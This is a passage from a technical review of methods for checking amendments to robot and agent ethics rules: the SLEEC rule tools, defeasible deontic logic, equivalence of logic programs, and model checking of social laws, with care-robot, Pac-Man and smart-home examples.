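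When LEGOS-SLEEC finds no issues, it produces what Feng and colleagues describe as a proof of correctness. For situational conflicts, this proof shows only that no rule's response is blocked at the moment the rule applies, not that the robot can always obey its rules.

### Nine sets of rules

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including a care robot for the home, a robot that helps people dress, a drone that detects tree diseases and software for emergency triage. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers worked in small teams to write 233 rules, 15 to 39 for each system. The teams first reviewed their rules by hand. They then went through the tool's reports with its developers and decided which problems were real.

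The analysis took less than a minute per system on a laptop. It found:

- no vacuous conflicts;
- 20 situational conflicts, each involving two or three rules;
- 8 redundancies, none of them intentional;
- 2 cases of restrictiveness, both in a system that monitors whether drivers are paying attention;
- 38 real cases of insufficiency, with at least one in every system.

The teams dismissed six other reports of insufficiency because their own descriptions of the bad behaviour had been too general. Feng and colleagues found no vacuous conflicts, which they attribute to the earlier manual review. An older tool, AutoCheck, found none either. The reviewers had understandably missed the situational conflicts, which arose only under narrow conditions that typically involved two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in a system.

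The real problems add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62 and its record of repairs covers 63. *LEGOS-SLEEC*, the 2025 paper about the tool, gives 40 for the same number of rules. The figures for the separate checks are more useful than any of these totals.

When the teams repaired their rules, 60% of the changes added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% removed one and 7% merged existing rules. The large share of additions is unsurprising, since more than half of the problems were cases of insufficiency and a new rule is the obvious way to forbid something. But one system, which makes self-driving cars give way to emergency vehicles, accounts for 20 of the 52 added rules. The teams also had to define 15 new events or measures, so some repairs required the system to detect or do something new. Each added rule is an amendment that can create new conflicts, so the checks need to run again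 after a repair.

The study has several limitations. Co-authors of the paper wrote the rules, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the co-authors who developed the method. The rule writers also judged the reports and the tool's usefulness, and there was no control group. The sample was small, with only nine systems, although preparing and evaluating them took about 140 hours. The study is good evidence that people recognise most of the reported problems as real, and that a careful review by hand leaves many of them in place. However, it did not measure how many problems the tool missed, so it provides little evidence of how many remain after the tool has finished.

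### Comparing rules two at a time

SLEECVAL, an older tool, checks pairs of rules for conflicts and redundancies. It translates them into tock-CSP, a formal language for describing processes that uses an event called *tock* to mark each unit of time. The FDR program then explores how the processes can behave together. Checking pairs is enough to find the clash between the care robot's rules about falls and refusals, but not problems that involve three rules at once, such as those about nurses, family and privacy, or the two curtain rules that together make a third redundant. AutoCheck used satisfiability to check for vacuous conflicts and redundancies, and N-Check adds checks for situational conflicts, restrictiveness and insufficiency.

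Feng and colleagues did not compare how many problems the tools find, because the tools define the problems differently. The home robot's clash between a smoke alarm and a ban on calling without assent after a fall, described earlier, shows how much this can matter. Calinescu and colleagues give the length of the ban as four minutes in the rule but three in their discussion. With a four-minute ban, an alarm in the first two minutes after the fall makes a violation unavoidable, because the robot must call within two minutes of the alarm. If the alarm comes later, the robot can wait out the ban and still call in time.

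They propose to shorten the ban to one minute. This works if the alarm follows the fall, because the ban always ends before the two minutes are over. But suppose the alarm comes first and the person falls 90 seconds later, before the robot has called. The robot then has 30 seconds left to call, but the ban lasts for 60. This is still a situational conflict under Feng and colleagues' definition. In SLEECVAL, two rules conflict only if no robot could always obey both, and a robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm would avoid this clash.

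The shorter ban also has a drawback, because it gives a person who does not want help only one minute of protection, even when there is no fire. In the implementation that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the smoke alarm takes priority over the ban, which resolves the conflict whatever the order of events. However, the written rules do not include this priority, so a tool that analyses only the rules cannot take it into account.

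### Better explanations and generated rules

Much of the work since 2024 has focused on making the results easier to understand and use. The original LEGOS-SLEEC illustrated a conflict by showing the value of every measure at every moment. The 2025 version shows only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules, which removed more than 80% of the values in its test cases. Four people, including a doctor and a philosopher, tried both versions, and each resolved problems faster with the new one. However, they worked on a different system with each version, and the new one also autocompleted rules as they typed.

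SLEECVAL's output is even harder to read, since it reports a conflict as a list of events and units of time. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) pass this list to a language model, together with the rules and a description of the system. The model explains the conflict in ordinary language and suggests two ways to resolve it. In a small study, two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to repair a rule set with deliberate errors. Both groups fixed all four faulty rules with the language model, one group in half the time, but fixed only two of four without it before time ran out. Both groups used the model first, so practice cannot explain the difference, but tiredness might. Participants also reported that some suggested rules contained syntax errors.

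SLEECVAL can check whether a suggested repair removes the conflict, but not whether it is the right repair. For example, deleting the care robot's duty to call a nurse would remove the conflict just as well as adding a sensible exception.

Language models might also help find conflicts that formal checks miss because a solver treats the names of events as unrelated symbols. For example, a solver detects no conflict between a duty to perform *CallNurse* and a ban on *ContactStaff*, although calling a nurse is a way of contacting staff. According to Kleijwegt and colleagues, *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) uses language models to identify how a system's capabilities are related in meaning, to make the analysis more accurate.

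Software can also generate the rules themselves, with or without a language model. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* starts from a diagram of a system's goals and tasks and uses fixed templates to turn each task into SLEEC rules. One template requires the system to start a task when a certain event occurs, another requires it to carry the task out within a time limit, and another forbids it to continue when an obstacle arises. LEGOS-SLEEC then checks the rules, which is how it found the deadlock over outdoor monitoring described earlier. Two generated rules conflict there: one requires the system to carry out the monitoring within 300 seconds of starting it, and the other forbids this once the new consent profile takes effect. People still have to decide which rule should give way.

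A robot can break its rules even when they do not conflict. Calinescu and colleagues describe a further check that compares a model of the robot's design with its rules. In their example, the engineers designed the home robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The robot is fetching ingredients for a meal when someone falls, and the person agrees to a call for help. The program finds a run in which the robot makes the call after five minutes, although the rule allows only four.

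## What changes when rules have exceptions?

In classical logic, the rule *fall* → O *call* requires a call after every fall. An author who wants exceptions has to write them into the rule, as SLEEC rules do with "unless". But nobody can foresee every exception to an ethical or legal rule. Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, discuss a car accident in which the law puts the driver's safety before a pet dog's. If the car drives itself, the driver is software, and protecting the software before the dog would be hard to defend. Yu and Lu therefore treat legal norms as defeasible, so a stronger norm can override their conclusions, and use strict rules only for steps that logic guarantees.

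With defeasible rules, people can add an exception without editing the old rule. But an addition can also remove old conclusions without causing a contradiction. A test for conservative extension checks only for conclusions that an amendment adds, so it misses any that the amendment removes.

### The care robot with defeasible rules

Defeasible deontic logic extends defeasible logic, which Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, defines in detail. A rule base can contain:

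- facts, such as *fall*;
- strict rules, written with →, whose conclusions are certain if their conditions are;
- defeasible rules, written with ⇒;
- defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never establish one;
- a superiority relation, which says which of two rules with opposite conclusions is stronger.

The deontic version adds rules whose conclusions are duties, and it treats O *p* and O ¬*p* as opposites. The care robot's rules become:

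- *fall* ⇒ O *call* (the fall rule);
- *refuse* ⇒ O *record* (the recording rule);
- *refuse* ⇒ O ¬*call* (the refusal rule, which the staff add).

| Facts | Old rules | Refusal rule added | Fall rule also ranked above refusal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no duties | no duties | no duties |
| *fall* | O *call* | O *call* | O *call* |
| *refuse* | O *record* | O *record*, O ¬*call* | O *record*, O ¬*call* |
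| *fall*, *refuse* | O *call*, O *record* | O *record* | O *call*, O *record* |

Unlike in classical logic, the amendment does not rule out a patient who falls and refuses help, and such a patient does not cause a contradiction. Defeasible rules allow inference only from condition to conclusion, so the robot cannot infer from a fall that the patient has not refused help. The robot still has a duty to record the refusal, but it no longer has a duty to call, nor does it have a duty not to call. Ranking the fall rule above the refusal rule restores O *call*, while the opposite ranking would give O ¬*call*.

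### When a conclusion holds

Maher's logic has two strengths of proof. A definite proof uses only facts and strict rules, and a defeasible proof can use the other rules too. For each strength, the logic can also establish that a proof is impossible, which gives four kinds of result about a statement *q*:

- **+Δ *q***: *q* is a fact, or some strict rule for *q* has only conditions with +Δ.
- **−Δ *q***: *q* is not a fact, and every strict rule for *q* has a condition with −Δ.
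- **+∂ *q***: *q* has a defeasible proof.
- **−∂ *q***: *q* demonstrably has no defeasible proof.

+∂ *q* holds if +Δ *q* does. Otherwise it requires all of the following:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule for *q* applies, which means that all its conditions have +∂.
2. The opposite of *q* has −Δ.
3. Every rule for the opposite, including any defeater, either has a condition with −∂ or is weaker than some rule for *q* that applies.

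−∂ *q* requires −Δ *q* and at least one reason why the defeasible proof of *q* fails. The proof fails if every strict or defeasible rule for *q* has a condition with −∂, if the opposite of *q* has +Δ, or if a rule for the opposite applies and every stronger rule for *q* has a condition with −∂.

When the facts are *fall* and *refuse*, +∂ O *call* holds under the old rules because the fall rule applies and no rule opposes it. After the amendment, the refusal rule also applies. The fall rule is not stronger than the refusal rule, so requirement 3 fails and the result is −∂ O *call*. The same reasoning with the two rules exchanged gives −∂ O ¬*call*. If the fall rule were stronger, it would meet requirement 3 and +∂ O *call* would hold again.

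Rules for the same conclusion can together override the rules against it if each opposing rule ranks below at least one of them. Suppose the staff add *bleeding* ⇒ O *call* and *night* ⇒ O ¬*call*, and rank the fall rule above the refusal rule and the bleeding rule above the night rule. If a bleeding patient falls at night and refuses help, the robot must call, although neither rule for calling outranks both rules against it. Someone who compared only the fall rule and the night rule would find that neither outranks the other and might wrongly conclude that the robot has no duty to call.

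A circular amendment can also remove a duty. Suppose the staff add *resting* ⇒ *undisturbed*, *undisturbed* ⇒ *resting* and *resting* ⇒ O ¬*call*, and the only fact is *fall*. Deriving O *call* requires first proving −∂ *resting*, which requires −∂ *undisturbed*, which in turn requires −∂ *resting*. Neither +∂ O *call* nor −∂ O *call* can therefore be derived, and the robot loses its duty although nothing suggests that the patient is resting. Maher notes that the logic does not detect such loops, and expects a version that detects them to take quadratic time.

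### Comparing conclusions in both directions

Maher calls two rule bases conclusion equivalent if they have the same consequences. Before any facts are added, the care robot's old and amended bases are conclusion equivalent, but their consequences differ once a patient refuses help. A useful test therefore has to compare the bases under every combination of facts that might occur and check for both gained and lost consequences.

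For the care robot, this test finds one new duty and one lost duty. A refusal alone now gives O ¬*call*, as the staff intended. A fall with a refusal no longer gives O *call*, and the staff need to decide whether they intended that too. Checking only for new duties would miss this loss, because the amended base adds no duty in that case.

Each comparison is fast because, as Maher proves, a program can compute all the consequences of a propositional base in time proportional to its length. The algorithm deletes each established condition from the rules that contain it, and deletes each rule with a failed condition. When a rule has no conditions left, its conclusion becomes a candidate. The algorithm deletes each condition or rule at most once, which keeps the running time linear. Reasoning in most other propositional logics with exceptions is intractable. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning*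 (2020) proves a similar linear result for a related logic, but inference in that logic takes exponential time for arbitrary rule bases, which can contain rules with variables.

The main difficulty is the number of comparisons, which doubles with each additional yes-or-no condition. Suppose a run takes one millisecond and each combination of conditions needs one run before the amendment and one after. Checking 20 conditions then takes about 35 minutes, while checking 33 takes more than six months.

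Probably no shortcut works for every amendment. Rules can encode a logic puzzle so that *solved* follows exactly when the facts satisfy every line of the puzzle. An amendment *solved* ⇒ O ¬*call* then makes a difference only if the puzzle has a solution, and every known method for answering such questions takes exponential time in the worst case. But many amendments are much easier to check, because a new rule can affect only its own conclusion, the opposite conclusion, and whatever depends on either. For the refusal rule, the staff need to test only the duties about calling, and only in cases with a refusal.

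### Which additions are harmless?

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a sentence never removes a conclusion. Engelfriet's *Monotonicity and Persistence in Preferential Logics* describes two weaker conditions from Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor. Cautious monotony requires old conclusions to remain if the base already supported the added sentence. Rational monotony requires them to remain unless the base supported the negation of that sentence.

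The amended care-robot base fails rational monotony, and it should. Given only a fall, it supports O *call* and does not support ¬*refuse*, yet adding *refuse* removes the duty. Cautious monotony is harder to give up, since learning something that one had already concluded should not change anything else. But Maher's proof conditions allow exceptions even to this principle. Consider these rules:

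- *slide* ⇒ *fall*: a patient who slides out of a chair has normally fallen.
- *fall* → O *call*: this is now a strict rule.
- *refuse* ⇒ O ¬*call*: this rule ranks above the strict one.

Suppose the facts are *slide* and *refuse*. The robot concludes *fall* only defeasibly, so the strict rule has no more force than a defeasible one, and the ranking gives O ¬*call*. If a nurse then confirms the fall and enters it as a fact, the strict rule gives a definite proof of O *call*, which no ranking can override. The robot's duty reverses because the nurse confirmed something it had already concluded. Giving certain knowledge more weight may be reasonable, but tests should then include *fall* both as a fact and as a conclusion from other rules.

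Engelfriet asks which sentences people can add to any premises without losing conclusions in preferential logics. These logics rank models from better to worse, and a sentence is a conclusion if it is true in all the best models of the premises. For the care robot, we can treat O *call* as a single symbol and write the fall rule as (*fall* ∧ ¬*exempt*) → O *call*. Of two models that agree about falls and refusals, we prefer the one where the patient is not exempt. A fall then gives O *call*, because *exempt* is false in all the best models. If the staff add *refuse* → *exempt*, a fall is no longer enough, because in some of the best models the patient now refuses help and is exempt. The robot also needs the premise that the patient is not refusing.

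An addition is harmless if it stays true whenever one moves from a model to a better one. The proof is short:

1. Take a best model *m* of the old premises together with the addition.
2. If the old premises had a better model than *m*, the addition would be true there too, so *m* would not be a best model in step 1.
3. So *m* is already a best model of the old premises, and all the old conclusions are true in it.

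Adding *fall*, *refuse* or ¬*exempt* is harmless because each stays true when we move to a better model. Adding *refuse* → *exempt* is not harmless, since the move can make *exempt* false while *refuse* stays true. Testing whether a sentence stays true in better models is no easier than ordinary reasoning in Engelfriet's example logics, so he suggests checking the sentence's form instead. For one of these logics, the check is whether the word for exceptions always occurs under an odd number of negations. This check is fast but fails to recognize some harmless sentences.

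Engelfriet also asks which conclusions from given premises survive every addition. They are exactly the classical consequences if each model *m* has a sentence that is true only in *m* and the models worse than it. If a conclusion does not follow classically, it is false in some model *m* of the premises. Adding the sentence for *m* makes *m* the best remaining model, so the conclusion is lost. The care robot's small logic meets the condition because it has finitely many models and a sentence can describe any set of them. The staff therefore cannot protect a duty from all later amendments and still allow exceptions to it.

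### Agreement under every later addition

People also edit rules to make them shorter or clearer, and want to know that the edit will never matter. Researchers have studied this question for logic programs, whose rules can have conditions such as "not *disturbed*", meaning that nothing shows the patient to be disturbed. Compare two programs:

- Program A: *call* ← not *disturbed*
- Program B: *call*

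Both conclude *call*. If someone adds the fact *disturbed*, program B still concludes *call* but program A does not.

Adding *call* ← *disturbed* to program A closes this gap. The two programs then agree whatever facts are added to both, a property called uniform equivalence. But they diverge if both gain the rule *disturbed* ← *call*, which states that a call disturbs the patient. Program B yields both *call* and *disturbed*, while program A has no acceptable set of conclusions, called an answer set. If we assume the patient is not disturbed, the robot calls, which disturbs the patient and contradicts the assumption. If we assume the patient is disturbed, the call and the disturbance support only each other, and an answer set does not allow such circular support. *Automated Verification of Equivalence Properties in Advanced Logic Programs* (2023) describes a pair of programs that behave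 in the same way.

*Strongly equivalent logic programs* (Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde, 2001) studies the stricter notion of equivalence that this example requires. Two programs are strongly equivalent if they still have the same answer sets whenever the same program is added to both. *Characterization of Strongly Equivalent Logic Programs in Intermediate Logics* explains that this is true exactly when the programs are equivalent in here-and-there, a monotonic logic, which means that additions never remove conclusions. A single equivalence check in that logic therefore covers infinitely many possible additions.

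*Strong Equivalence Made Easy* tests strong equivalence by comparing pairs of sets. For the improved program A and program B, take the empty set and {*call*, *disturbed*}. Use the larger set to settle the "not" conditions, which removes *call* ← not *disturbed* from program A. The empty set satisfies the remaining rule, *call* ← *disturbed*, because the rule's condition is not met. It does not satisfy program B, which requires *call*. The pair therefore fits program A but not program B, so the programs are not strongly equivalent. Whenever two programs fail this test, they can be given different answer sets by adding the same rules to both, with at most one condition per rule. For the broad class of programs the paper considers, deciding strong equivalence is easier, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, than deciding whether two programs currently have the same answer sets.

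Strong equivalence suits a rewrite that should change nothing, but it is too strict for most amendments because it would reject any new rule that could ever make a difference.

### Amending the rules of Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues tested defeasible deontic logic on a program that had learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man from rewards. The program eats pellets in a maze with two ghosts. A power pellet makes the ghosts temporarily "scared", and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. Before each move, a supervisor passes the state of the game and the rules to a theorem prover called SPINdle, then removes every move that the rules forbid. If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor chooses among the least bad ones and records the situation. People can change the rules without retraining the program.

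Without any rules, a Pac-Man player trained to chase scared ghosts ate an average of 1.74 per game. Under a rule against eating ghosts, it ate about 43 in 1,000 games and still won about 91% of the games. In most violations, scared ghosts had blocked every direction Pac-Man could move.

Some amendments had unexpected effects. When the researchers removed the protection for orange ghosts, Pac-Man ate a blue one without breaking a rule, because the ghost became scared only after Pac-Man had committed to its move. They added rules to keep Pac-Man out of such positions. In larger tests with a better-trained player, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts even without the extra rules. Another amendment banned Pac-Man from the areas around the power pellets. It then ate no ghosts but lost every game, because some of the ordinary pellets it needed were in those areas. When the ban covered only the power pellets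 themselves, it won 13.9% of games.

The researchers also added permissions, using defeaters that block the ban on eating ghosts. Once Pac-Man had broken the ban, one permission let it eat any ghost, and the other let it eat only another ghost of the same colour. In 1,000 games with the broader permission, Pac-Man broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, while in 1,000 games with the narrower one, it broke the ban 57 times and ate 68 ghosts.

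Both permissions apply only after a violation, so they leave every conclusion about earlier moves unchanged. Neufeld and colleagues nevertheless report more violations than under the plain ban. They attribute the increase to the extra rewards, which they say taught the player to get into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. The evidence for this is weak, because counts of this size typically vary by about seven between batches of games. But if they are right, comparing the conclusions drawn from the same facts before and after an amendment misses part of its effect, because rules also affect which situations an agent gets into.

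### A conflict or no duty at all?

Defeasible rules make some amendments easier. The care robot's staff could add a rule about refusals without rewriting the one about falls, and the clash between the two rules did not affect the duty to record a refusal. Critics can reply that the conflict remains but now looks like the absence of a duty.

A consistency check will not reveal a conflict between defeasible rules. In defeasible deontic logic, a rule base is consistent if its facts and strict rules are consistent and its ranking contains no cycle. Adding defeasible rules therefore never causes an inconsistency, even if one of them is *fall* ⇒ O ¬*call*, which requires the robot not to call when a patient falls. The supervisor in the Pac-Man experiments treats an action as permitted if it is neither obligatory nor forbidden. If a patient fell and refused help, a robot built this way could be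 free to call or not, and its learned preferences would decide. The Pac-Man experiments provide little evidence about this danger, because most of their rule sets contained only prohibitions, which cannot conflict with one another.

The strict part of a rule base still needs the classical checks. Yu and Lu use an axiom that cancels a duty to do *y* if *x* is obligatory and preferred to *y*. Another of their axioms, as printed, makes *y* obligatory under the same conditions. Together they imply that an action preferred to another is never obligatory. The second axiom is probably misprinted, since the accompanying explanation fits a version with *x* and *y* exchanged in the last part. The axioms are still consistent, but a search for unwanted conclusions would expose the problem.

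A list of duties can fail to show a conflict, as the critics say, but the rules contain enough information to find it. Maher uses another result, +σ *q*, which means that some strict or defeasible rule for *q* applies, whether or not it prevails. If +σ holds for both O *call* and O ¬*call* but +∂ holds for neither, two applicable rules have blocked each other. If +σ holds for neither, no rule applies. Software that distinguished these cases could ask a nurse what to do in the first and let the robot choose in the second.

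This would not catch every gap. If the fall rule required the patient's assent, no rule about calling would apply to an unconscious patient, and the result would look the same as for a patient who needs no help.

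## What does model checking show about a new norm in a multi-agent system?

Model checking examines a model of the system that the rules govern, whereas the checks described so far examine only the rule base. For the care robot, that system includes the patient and the nurse. The result therefore depends on what the agents can do as well as on what the rules require.

### Social laws as deleted transitions

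Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Conservative Social Laws*, represent a multi-agent system as a Kripke structure. This is a graph whose nodes are the possible states of the system. Arrows called transitions lead from each state to the states that can come next, and each state has a label listing the variables that are true in it. A small structure for the care robot has four states and seven transitions, and starts in the state Well:

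| State | True variables | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Well | none | the patient stays well (Well) or falls (Fallen) |
| Fallen | *fall* | the robot calls a nurse (Called) or the patient refuses help (Refusing) |
| Refusing | *fall*, *refuse* | the robot calls a nurse anyway (Called) or waits (Refusing) |
| Called | *fall*, *call* | the nurse helps the patient up (Well) |

A path is an endless sequence of states in which every step follows a transition. Computation tree logic (CTL) makes statements about paths by combining two kinds of symbol:

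- A means "on every path from the current state", and E means "on at least one path from the current state".
- ○ *p* means that *p* is true in the next state, ♦ *p* that it is true now or at some later point, and □ *p* that it is true now and always.

Two properties of the care robot's system are worth protecting, and both are true in this structure:

- A□(*call* → *fall*): the robot calls a nurse only after a fall.
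- A□(*fall* → E♦ *call*): after a fall, the robot can still call a nurse.

A model checker tests a formula by finding the states in which each of its parts is true. For E♦ *call*, it starts with the state Called. It then adds every state with a transition into the set, which gives Fallen and Refusing. Repeating the step adds Well. The checker stops when a round adds nothing. Every earlier round adds at least one state, so the number of states limits the number of rounds.

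A social law is a set of transitions that agents must not take, and implementing the law means deleting them from the structure. Implementing the staff's ban on calling a nurse for a patient who refuses help deletes the transition from Refusing to Called. Ågotnes and colleagues require every reachable state to keep at least one outgoing transition, so that no law can leave the system stuck.

The care robot's laws conflict under this requirement. A duty to call after every fall removes the transition that lets the robot wait in Refusing. Each law is acceptable on its own, but together they leave no transition from Refusing, so they do not form a social law.

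### What survives a new law

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007), in *Normative System Games*, distinguish two kinds of CTL property. A universal property uses A but never E, and an existential property uses E but never A. In both kinds, "not" may stand only directly in front of a variable. They state a theorem about any structure and any social law:

- if a universal property is true before the law, it is still true afterwards;
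- if an existential property is true after the law, it was already true before.

This is because deleting transitions removes paths and never creates any, so whatever held on every path still holds on every path that remains. But something that was possible before the law may no longer be, because it may have depended on a path that the law removed.

The formula A□(*call* → *fall*) is universal, because *call* → *fall* is short for ¬*call* ∨ *fall*. It therefore stays true under the staff's ban and any later social law, and nobody has to check it again. The other formula, A□(*fall* → E♦ *call*), is false once the ban is in force. The model checker again starts with Called and adds Fallen and then Well, but it never adds Refusing. In that state the patient has fallen and refused help, and the robot can now only wait, so a call is no longer possible.

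Since this formula contains both A and E, the theorem does not determine how an amendment will affect it, and a further law can make it true again. For example, a second law that forbids patients to refuse help deletes the transition from Fallen to Refusing. The formula then passes because nobody can reach the state in which it was false, but the staff would probably not consider the problem fixed. Such mixed properties need a new check after every amendment, and if one passes, it is worth checking whether the situation it was meant for can still occur.

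The ban on stuck states matters most for properties that require something to happen eventually. Under the duty to call, A□(*fall* → A♦ *call*) is true, so every fall eventually leads to a call. If a later law could delete the last transition out of Refusing, the robot would be stuck there without calling anyone. The formula would still be vacuously true there, because it covers only endless paths and none would pass through Refusing.

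The theorem also covers repeals, which restore transitions. A repeal preserves every existential property but can break a universal one. If the staff repealed the duty to call, the robot could again wait forever beside a patient who refuses help.

### Laws that change no CTL property

*Conservative Social Laws* uses the example of a laptop that an administrator can hand to the director or to one of three teachers. The director can keep it or give it back, and a teacher can keep it, give it back or pass it to a colleague. The structure has a separate state for each teacher, but its three variables record only whether the administrator, the director or a teacher has the laptop, not which teacher.

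Suppose a law forbids the administrator to hand the laptop directly to teacher 1. That teacher can still get it from a colleague, and no formula can distinguish one teacher from another, so every CTL property keeps its truth value. The exact condition for this is bisimulation, a way of pairing the states of two structures so that:

- paired states have the same true variables;
- if either state in a pair has a transition, the other has a transition to a state paired with its destination.

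Two structures are bisimilar if such a pairing exists and includes the pair of initial states. Ågotnes and colleagues cite the result that structures are bisimilar exactly when they agree on every CTL formula. In the laptop example, we can pair each state with itself and every teacher with every other teacher. When the old system moves from the administrator to teacher 1, the new one can move to teacher 2 instead.

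The care robot's ban fails this test. Refusing is the only state where *refuse* is true, so it has to be paired with itself. It has a transition to a state where *call* is true before the ban, but not after.

As with conservative extension, the result depends on the vocabulary. If the laptop structure had a variable for "teacher 1 has the laptop", a CTL formula could express that the administrator can give teacher 1 the laptop in the next step, and the law would make that formula false.

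### Finding a law that changes little

Testing whether a given law achieves an objective takes time polynomial in the size of the structure and the formula. A program only has to delete the forbidden transitions and run the model checker. (The structure itself may be huge, since each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states.)

Finding a law that achieves an objective is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. In the care robot's structure, three states have two transitions each, and for each state a law can delete either transition or neither. This gives 27 possible laws, including the one that forbids nothing. With 20 such states there would be almost 3.5 billion.

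Several laws may achieve the same objective, and Ågotnes and colleagues argue for choosing the one that changes least, because people are more likely to accept it. They call such a law conservative. In their usage the word means "closest to the existing system" and has nothing to do with conservative extension. They propose five ways to measure the distance between the old system and the new one:

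| Measure | Distance |
|---|---|
| Transitions | how many transitions the law deletes |
| Transitions after merging | the same count, after merging states that no CTL formula can tell apart |
| Features | how many properties on a chosen list the law makes false |
| Ranked features | the rank of the most important property lost |
| Ranked transitions | the rank of the most important transition deleted |

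Counting transitions is simple but crude. The law about teacher 1 has a distance of 1 even though it changes no CTL property, and the distance falls to 0 if we merge the three teachers' states. The count can also be the same for laws with very different effects. One of the objectives in *Conservative Social Laws* is that the director should never have a choice about what to do with the laptop. If we merge the teachers into one state, one deletion achieves this, whether the law forbids the director to keep the laptop or to give it back. But if the director can't give it back, nobody else will ever get the laptop once the director has it.

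The care robot's ban also deletes only one of seven transitions, so by this count it is about as conservative as a law can be. But it removes every way to get a nurse to a patient who has fallen and refuses help.

A list of features works better here if it includes "after a fall, the robot can still call a nurse". Like a protected vocabulary, the list reflects someone's decision about what should stay the same, but it protects particular properties rather than everything that can be said in certain words. Ågotnes and colleagues themselves point out a drawback of ranking the features. A law that destroys every property below the top rank still counts as closer to the old system than a law that destroys a single top-ranked property.

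A further law can reduce the number of lost features, although they claim it never does. The care robot's ban loses the feature about calling after a fall, and the law that forbids patients to refuse help restores it, so the distance from the original system falls from 1 to 0. Someone who searched only for the smallest distance might therefore prefer the two laws together to the ban alone. The claim is true if all the features are existential, because removing more transitions cannot restore a lost possibility.

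### When some agents break the law

Deleting a transition from the model means assuming that no agent can take it any more. In their survey for the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan call this regimentation and contrast it with sanctions, which respond to violations after they occur. Regimentation suits a robot whose controller can block a forbidden action. Sanctions leave agents more freedom, but they work only if someone can observe the violations.

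The survey also notes that norms can forbid states, actions or whole patterns of behaviour, and that more expressive norms are harder to verify. A ban on calling within 30 minutes after a refusal forbids a pattern. To express this ban by deleting transitions, a modeller would have to split the Refusing state into many states that record how much time has passed.

In Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, the question is what a norm achieves if only some agents comply. Their example has four agents who share one printer, two scanners and three PCs:

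- agent *a* needs the printer and a PC;
- agent *b* needs the printer and a scanner;
- agent *c* needs a scanner and a PC;
- agent *d* needs only a scanner.

Under the norm, an agent that holds everything it needs must release it all at its next turn. The norm is meant to ensure that every agent always gets another chance to hold everything it needs. If *a* or *b* ignores the norm, that agent can keep the only printer forever. If only *a* and *b* comply, the norm still fails because *c* and *d* can each keep a scanner. The norm achieves its objective if *a*, *b* and at least one of *c* and *d* comply.

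When the objective is universal, as here, more compliance can only help, because it deletes more transitions. But deleting transitions can destroy an existential property. For example, if only *b* complies, it is possible that *b* never gets what it needs, but this is impossible if *a*, *b* and *c* all comply. Showing in general that a group's compliance is sufficient therefore requires considering every larger group as well, and the problem is co-NP-complete. This means that a single larger group for which the norm fails is easy to check, but ruling out all such groups may take exponential time. In *NORMC*, Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes present a model checker, intended for learning and exploration, for a version of CTL that can express facts about compliance.

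Agents may have no reason to comply with a norm even when it benefits all of them. In *Normative System Games*, two agents share one resource, and each ranks its goals for controlling it. A norm that makes each agent hand over the resource after every turn moves both two places up their rankings, but an agent who ignores the norm while the other obeys it moves up three. A check that only deletes the forbidden transitions would not reveal this incentive, because it assumes that both agents comply. The problem is less pressing for a care robot than for the people around it, such as visitors, because staff can program the robot to comply.

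### Verifying agents that reason about ethics

Other researchers have used model checking to test the decisions of a single agent. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) studies a system called ETHAN. As Dennis and Slavkovik describe it, ETHAN deals with exceptional situations by choosing among plans from separate planning software. Each plan comes with a list of the ethical concerns it violates, and a policy ranks these concerns. ETHAN prefers plans with less serious violations and, when the violations are equally serious, the plan with the fewest violations.

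To verify this, the researchers replaced the planning software with a component that generates plans at random and labels them with any combination of concerns. The model checker covered every combination and established that ETHAN never selects a plan if an alternative violates only less serious concerns. The result holds for a given ranking, so an amendment that reorders the concerns requires a new run. It also depends on the labels being correct. If the planning software fails to label a plan as dangerous to someone, ETHAN can choose that plan without violating the verified property.

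Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, deal more directly with amendments. Their agent, JUNO, controls a smart home and changes its ethical settings according to context. Each context has a condition, such as *night*, and a list of changes that apply while the condition is true. At night, for example, being able to see has no value for the residents, and being awake has a small negative value. People can add a context without rewriting the default settings.

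JUNO has a simple consistency check, which requires any two contexts that can hold at the same time to agree on every value they both set. Suppose someone adds a context for reading in which being able to see is worth 10 points. The night context sets the same value to 0, and residents may read at night, so the new context fails. The check prevents the result from depending on the order in which JUNO applies the changes. The researchers use model checking to test whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable, since the consistency check does not test this.

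Two versions of the agent were tested. The utilitarian version chooses the action with the best total consequences. The Kantian version rejects any action that uses someone as a means unless one of the action's goals also benefits that person. If noisy children are disturbing a parent who wants to watch television, the utilitarian agent switches on a games console to keep them quiet. The Kantian agent switches it on only if the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, which benefit the children.

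Dennis and colleagues verified that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. The model checker proved this property for both versions, checking every combination of contexts and every order in which they could change. When a property fails, a model checker returns a counterexample, which here would be a sequence of contexts after which the agent does not evacuate. Someone who has just added a context could use this to find the mistake.

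The Kantian agent's principle only rejects actions and does not choose among the rest. On an ordinary evening with quiet children, it gives the agent no more reason to turn on the lights than to evacuate the house. Dennis and colleagues therefore let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the permitted actions, so their verification result for the Kantian agent applies to a combination of the two theories. They report no state counts or running times, which makes it hard to judge how many contexts the method could handle.

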